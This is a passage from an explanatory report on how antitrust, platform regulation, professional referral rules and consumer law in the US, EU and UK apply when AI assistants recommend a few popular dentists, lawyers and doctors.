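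A buyer can also stay under the threshold by buying one practice at a time. If one of ten equal dentists buys a second practice, the HHI rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Buying a third raises it to 1,600 and gives the owner a share of exactly 30%, which still doesn't trigger the guidelines' presumption. Buying a fourth raises the HHI to 2,200, which does trigger it.

The agencies may not hear of any of these purchases. In 2026, companies have to report a deal in advance only if it is worth more than about $134 million, and a dental practice sells for far less. The agencies can challenge a small deal, even years later, but someone has to notice it and think it worth a lawsuit. Under the 2023 guidelines they may assess a series of purchases together, which helps when each one is too small to harm competition by itself, but they still have to find out about the purchases.

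The best-known attempt to stop such a series of acquisitions is the FTC's 2023 lawsuit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that created it. The FTC alleged that they had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and then raised prices. In 2024 a judge dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, which by then held only a minority stake, but let the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners continue. Welsh Carson later settled. The FTC has had more success attaching conditions to large deals. In 2022 it required JAB, a buyer of veterinary clinics, to notify it of some future purchases that would otherwise be too small to report.

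Several states, including Oregon and Washington, now require notice of health care deals far below the federal reporting threshold. Law firms are better protected because nearly every state has long barred nonlawyers from owning them, which keeps out most private equity buyers. A law firm can still buy or merge with another.

### What the Google Shopping case covers

An AI company may also favour its own services, or its partners', over better rivals, which is called self-preferencing. In the leading case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google put that service in a prominent box at the top of its search results, while its ranking algorithms demoted rival services but did not apply to its own. The Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results, and that some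 rivals lost most of their traffic from Google after sudden demotions.

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision against Google in 2024. It also said that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own service. In Google's case, it mattered that the comparison sites relied heavily on search traffic and had no good substitute for it.

Those sites were competing with Google, so the case offers little help to a dentist, who doesn't compete with AI companies. An AI company that ran its own booking directory and hid Zocdoc's could be in much the same position as Google was. If an assistant named only the dentists in a partner's directory, a dentist outside it might argue under EU law that a dominant company was treating similar businesses differently. That dentist would have to prove that the assistant was dominant and that there was no good reason for the difference.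 The company could reply that it names providers whose appointments it can book. In the United States the argument would be weaker still, since even a monopolist is mostly free to choose whom it deals with.

It is uncertain whether rules against self-preferencing change rankings. Garcia Pires and colleagues describe a study of more than 8 million Amazon search results, in which Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher on average than similar products from other sellers. The gap shrank after the Commission brought Amazon under stricter rules in September 2023. Another team counted every place where Amazon shows a product, including search results, carousels and notifications, and found little evidence of favouritism.

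A third study they cite, which is closer to professional services, found that online travel agencies ranked hotels lower when they charged less on rival sites. A booking directory that supplies listings to AI assistants could do the same to a dentist who offers a discount to patients booking by phone. The dentist would have to choose between offering lower fees and being visible, and patients of every dentist in the directory could pay more.

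### The American remedies and AI

The first stage of the US search case ended with the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December 2025. The judge had refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, or to order a possible later sale of Android, and instead imposed rules of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes a six-year framework that avoids telling Google how to design its products.

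The rules cover AI products, although the case began in 2020, before chatbots were popular. Google may not require phone makers to install its AI products to get the Google Play app store, or stop them from installing a rival's assistant. It can still pay to be the default search engine or AI assistant, but only for a year at a time, and browser makers must stay free to promote competitors. Google must also give qualified competitors, including companies that make AI products, some of its data on web pages and how people use search.

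Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use them for up to 40% of its US queries. The limit falls after that so that competitors build their own search engines. The licence includes the local and map results that Google already supplies to other companies.

These rules govern how search engines and assistants reach users and what data rivals get. They leave Google free to rank businesses as it likes, so they would not directly put an overlooked dentist or lawyer on a shortlist. They might help indirectly by giving clients more assistants to choose from, since three assistants with separate lists name more practices than one does. But if the new rivals license Google's local results, their lists will initially resemble Google's. The licence excludes "synthetic queries", which may rule out searches an assistant runs on its own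 initiative, so the effect could be small.

The judgment against Google is still under appeal. In July 2026 federal enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding but bar Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers want Google banned from paying for default placement (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, so the court had yet to rule in early December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In the trial court they are still arguing over how much the order requires, and Google says the government's proposals go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

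Critics consider the remedies weak. In September 2026 a second judge, who had found that Google illegally monopolized some advertising technology, also declined to break the company up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that both judges left Google with the means it had used to monopolize. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Even a break-up would have done little for an overlooked dentist, because any buyer of Chrome would still have to decide which dentists to list first.

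### Europe's two digital laws

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a list of rules whether or not a court has found an abuse. One rule forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be fair and non-discriminatory. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The first designations, in 2023, covered six companies and 22 of their services, according to Garcia Pires and colleagues.

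Google Search is one of the 22 services on the European Commission's 2023 list under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), so its AI summaries are probably covered too. In March 2025 the Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, that in its preliminary view Google Search still favoured Google's own services. The 2023 list included no stand-alone assistants, and none appears to have been added since. The Commission could add one without a new law, because the DMA already covers search engines and virtual assistants.

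On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), after OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. The user threshold for gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is 45 million a month, so ChatGPT's search also looks large enough to be a gatekeeper, if it meets the other tests.

The DSA requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits, publish reports and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The new duties, which include transparency about advertising, apply from the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

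Neither the DMA nor the DSA guarantees a dentist in Lyon a mention. The dentist could complain under the DMA if Google Search ranked practices by an unfair rule, but ranking them by popularity is probably legally fair. The DSA's audits and data access could let researchers find out how often ChatGPT names the same few practices, without having to ask it thousands of repeated questions as they do now.

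The EU's designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026). Recommendations that the model makes from memory may therefore fall outside it. In the audit of 100 American cities, those recommendations were worse than the ones based on retrieved information.

### Britain's fair-ranking rule

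The United Kingdom has the most specific rule. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for it, without finding that it did anything wrong. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in search, where it handles more than 90% of British queries. The designation includes Google's AI features within search, AI Overviews and AI Mode, but leaves out the Gemini assistant because the share of people who used Gemini "in a way akin to general search" was very low, according to Press Gazette's *Google Search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The CMA is keeping that decision under review.

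The fair-ranking requirement takes effect on 17 December 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including those in its AI features. It may not consider whether a business advertises with Google or has exercised its legal rights against the company. It must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services, except for a period of up to six months when it launches a new feature.

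The rule protects any "publisher", which the CMA defines as anyone who puts content on the web. A dentist with a website qualifies.

Google would break the CMA's fair ranking rule if it dropped a Leeds practice from AI Mode's answers because the practice had stopped buying Google advertisements. It would most likely be within the rule if the practice disappeared because it has 14 reviews and its rivals have hundreds, since review counts are an objective criterion that applies to everyone alike. Some respondents asked for a tighter definition of "objective", with criteria that outsiders could check, but the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) concludes that the word's plain meaning is clear enough.

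Of all the rules, the complaints procedure comes closest to addressing concentration. Google must give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of any change they could adapt to, and must let them report any harm that a change does to the working of a UK market. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Ten dentists in one town would be too few, but the British Dental Association could easily find 50 members to complain. The CMA could then learn, for example, that a change had sent most new patients to large chains. Google wouldn't have to reverse the change, and a ranking that had always favoured the chains wouldn't trigger the procedure.

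Paid results fall outside the rule. Several businesses that responded to the consultation, including Yelp, wanted a wider scope, and some said that paid and unpaid results are becoming harder to tell apart. The CMA saw no new argument for including paid results. It lists more transparency in search advertising and fair treatment for specialised search services, which would include directories of professionals, as possible later measures.

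A second British proposal could matter more to overlooked practices. The CMA (2026) has consulted on a user-choice requirement for Google search, under which people would pick a search service from a screen. The screen would have 12 places and be open to AI assistants (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). The CMA was still weighing the responses in early November (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

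In the earlier example of a town with 200 dentists and three assistants that each name a different eight, the HHI of recommendations was 825 when one assistant had 80% of users. If a choice screen cut that assistant's share to 60% and gave its two rivals 20% each, the HHI would fall to 550. But the benefit would largely disappear if all three assistants relied on the same directory and named the same dentists.

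### Does sharing an assistant amount to collusion?

When thousands of clients follow one assistant to the same three dentists, the result can look coordinated. Competition law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or shut out a rival, even through a middleman. Lawyers call an agreement made through a middleman a hub-and-spoke arrangement, because the competitors are connected only through that hub.

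The clients, though, are not competitors, and they have not agreed on anything with each other. Neither have the dentists, who may not even know that an assistant is recommending them. Similar behaviour alone is not an agreement under American or European law. This is true even if every assistant names the same dentists, for instance because they all found the same prominent websites, as long as each AI company made its own choice.

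Competitors that use the same software break competition law only if something more connects them. In a Lithuanian case that reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2016, the operator of a booking system sent travel agencies a message capping online discounts at 3% and changed the software to match. The court held that agencies which knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it could be presumed to have colluded. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave the company private data on their rents and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. In 2025 an American appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had all bought another company's pricing software, because they had not agreed with one another to follow its recommendations and it did not pool their confidential data.

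An AI assistant would raise a competition law question if the company behind it also sold the dentists it recommends a fee-setting tool that drew on each dentist's private fees. The question would also arise if the recommended dentists agreed to let the assistant divide the town's patients between them, or if two AI companies agreed on which practices to leave out.

Garcia Pires and colleagues note that price rises caused by algorithms are illegal only if an authority can establish collusion or abuse of dominance. This excludes the harm to buyers in Affonso's simulation, where the platform and the sellers had no agreement.

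### Paying for a recommendation

The professions have their own rules about paying for clients, most of them older than the internet. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.2, the template for most states' rules, a lawyer may not give anyone something of value for recommending the lawyer's services. The main exception allows lawyers to pay the reasonable cost of advertising.

The association's official comments define a recommendation as a communication that vouches for a lawyer's abilities, character or other professional qualities. A directory that only lists lawyers by field isn't making one. Lawyers may also pay a company for client leads, as long as the company doesn't recommend them or give the impression that it analysed the client's legal problem to decide whom to suggest.

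An assistant often discusses a client's problem, such as a custody dispute, and then names a firm that it describes as experienced and well regarded. If the firm had paid to be named, the payment would almost certainly break the rule in a state that follows the model. The firm could still buy a labelled advertisement beneath the answer.

The lawyer directory Avvo used to sell fixed-price legal services and charge the lawyers a marketing fee for each one. In 2017 New York's state bar association advised that lawyers could not pay the fee, partly because Avvo's ratings amounted to recommending those lawyers. New Jersey's committees also objected, and Avvo closed the service the next year. AI assistants usually cite star ratings as the reason for their choices, so a fee for each client that an assistant sends looks vulnerable to the same objection that New York raised.

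In health care, breaking the rule can be a crime. The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and wilfully pay or receive anything of value for referring a patient, or for recommending a service, that a federal programme such as Medicare pays for. Both the doctor and the AI company could therefore be liable. Federal law mostly leaves private patients to the states, many of which have their own bans on kickbacks or on sharing professional fees.

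Online booking directories seem to do what the statute forbids, since doctors pay them for new patients. The official exemption for referral services doesn't cover a charge per booking, because it requires fees that don't depend on how many patients the service sends. Nevertheless, in advisory opinions in 2019 and 2023, the inspector general of the US health department said it would not penalise an online directory that charges doctors for clicks or bookings. Its reasons included that the fees reflected fair market value and did not depend on whether a federal programme covered the patient. An opinion protects only the company that asked for it.

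A directory shows a page of doctors and lets the patient choose. A patient who has spent ten minutes discussing a painful knee with an assistant may trust its suggestion much as they would trust their own doctor's or nurse's. The inspector general has long been more suspicious of marketing by people whom patients trust for medical advice, and could therefore reasonably treat a paid mention in an assistant's answer more strictly than a sponsored listing in a directory.

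Dentists and financial advisers have looser rules. The American Dental Association's ethics code counts it as fee splitting when a dentist pays for marketing with a share of patients' fees, which leaves room for a flat charge per lead. Advisory firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission may pay for endorsements if the endorser clearly discloses the payment and the conflict of interest. In England and Wales, solicitors may not pay or receive referral fees in personal injury cases, but they may in most other work if they tell the client.

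These rules determine whether the company behind a powerful assistant could charge for access. In the earlier example, the company charged 200 dentists $100 for each new patient. It could probably do that for privately insured patients in many states, because the fee is flat. Charging for Medicare or Medicaid patients would expose everyone involved to prosecution, unless the arrangement closely resembled the directories that the inspector general has approved. Law firms could not pay to be named at all, though they could buy advertising.

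The rules also disadvantage new firms. A new law firm with no reviews can't pay to appear in an assistant's answer, while an established one appears without paying because the web has many pages about it. Firms can legally buy labelled advertisements instead, but these favour firms with money, which are often the established ones.

### Ads and booking fees inside assistants

AI companies have so far taken different positions on paid placement. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest plans. It said the advertisements would be labelled, would appear below the answer and would not influence it. It also said it would not show them near sensitive subjects such as health, which at that point kept them away from most conversations about choosing a doctor. Anthropic announced the following month that Claude would carry no advertising.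 Google has put advertisements in AI Overviews since 2024. The companies set these policies themselves and can change them.

Labels separate advertising from recommendations, as the rule for lawyers requires. Booking fees are harder to separate from recommendations. Nobody pays Gemini to recommend a doctor, but its booking link shows only doctors who pay Zocdoc, so the fee affects which doctors it can offer. If Google took a share of each fee, it would gain from steering patients towards these doctors, and the arrangement would look more like payment for referrals.

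Consumer law covers what businesses tell clients. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that passes off an advertisement as an impartial recommendation, since that is deceptive. Since 2022, EU law has banned search results that hide that a business paid for its position. On 24 November 2026, when Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to personal AI agents as it does to any other product, and that businesses must not mislead consumers or omit key information. A British client whose assistant picked a solicitor because of an undisclosed payment would have a strong complaint, but might never learn of the payment.

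### Which rule reaches which harm

The table matches the harms to the rules that come closest to covering them. The harms in the last four rows follow most directly from assistants recommending popular providers.

| Harm | Closest rule | Does it reach the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite buys its rivals | Merger law | Yes, if an authority notices in time |
| An AI company hides rival directories | Abuse of dominance, the DMA, UK fair ranking | Yes for Google Search in the EU and UK; elsewhere only if the company is dominant |
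| Google drops a practice that stopped advertising | UK fair ranking | Yes, from 17 December 2026, but not in Gemini |
| A firm pays to be recommended | Professional rules and kickback law | Mostly, for lawyers and for federally insured patients |
| An assistant hides that a firm has paid | Consumer law | Yes, if somebody discovers the payment |
| Favourites fix fees through shared software | Cartel law | Yes, with evidence of an agreement |
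| Popularity alone fills one practice and lengthens its queue | None | No |
| An assistant never names a good new practice | None | No |
| All assistants name the same practices | None | No |
| Better matching lets providers raise their fees | Unfair-pricing law in the EU and UK | Only for a dominant provider, so hardly ever |

Competition law targets companies that harm rivals to help themselves. The biases that Fletcher and colleagues describe can shut out a new dentist even when an assistant is designed only to help the patient, and the dentist then has no case because nobody has done anything wrong. Garcia Pires and colleagues add that regulators are unsure whether harm from recommendation systems falls under antitrust, consumer protection or data law, which can delay any response.

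A rule that reached these harms would have to control whom assistants recommend. For example, a regulator could require assistants to reserve some places for newcomers, but it would then share responsibility when a newcomer's work turned out badly. It would also have to decide what counts as a fair share in every town and profession. These are good reasons to let AI companies and professional bodies try such measures first.

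In Britain, the CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if it finds that some feature of the market harms competition, even if no company has broken the law. It investigated vets after large groups had bought more than half of the country's practices, and in October 2025 it proposed that practices should publish their prices and say which group owns them. Its current study of private dentistry could lead to a similar investigation. Requiring practices to disclose their owners would let customers, and the AI assistants they ask, see when several names on a shortlist belong to the same chain.
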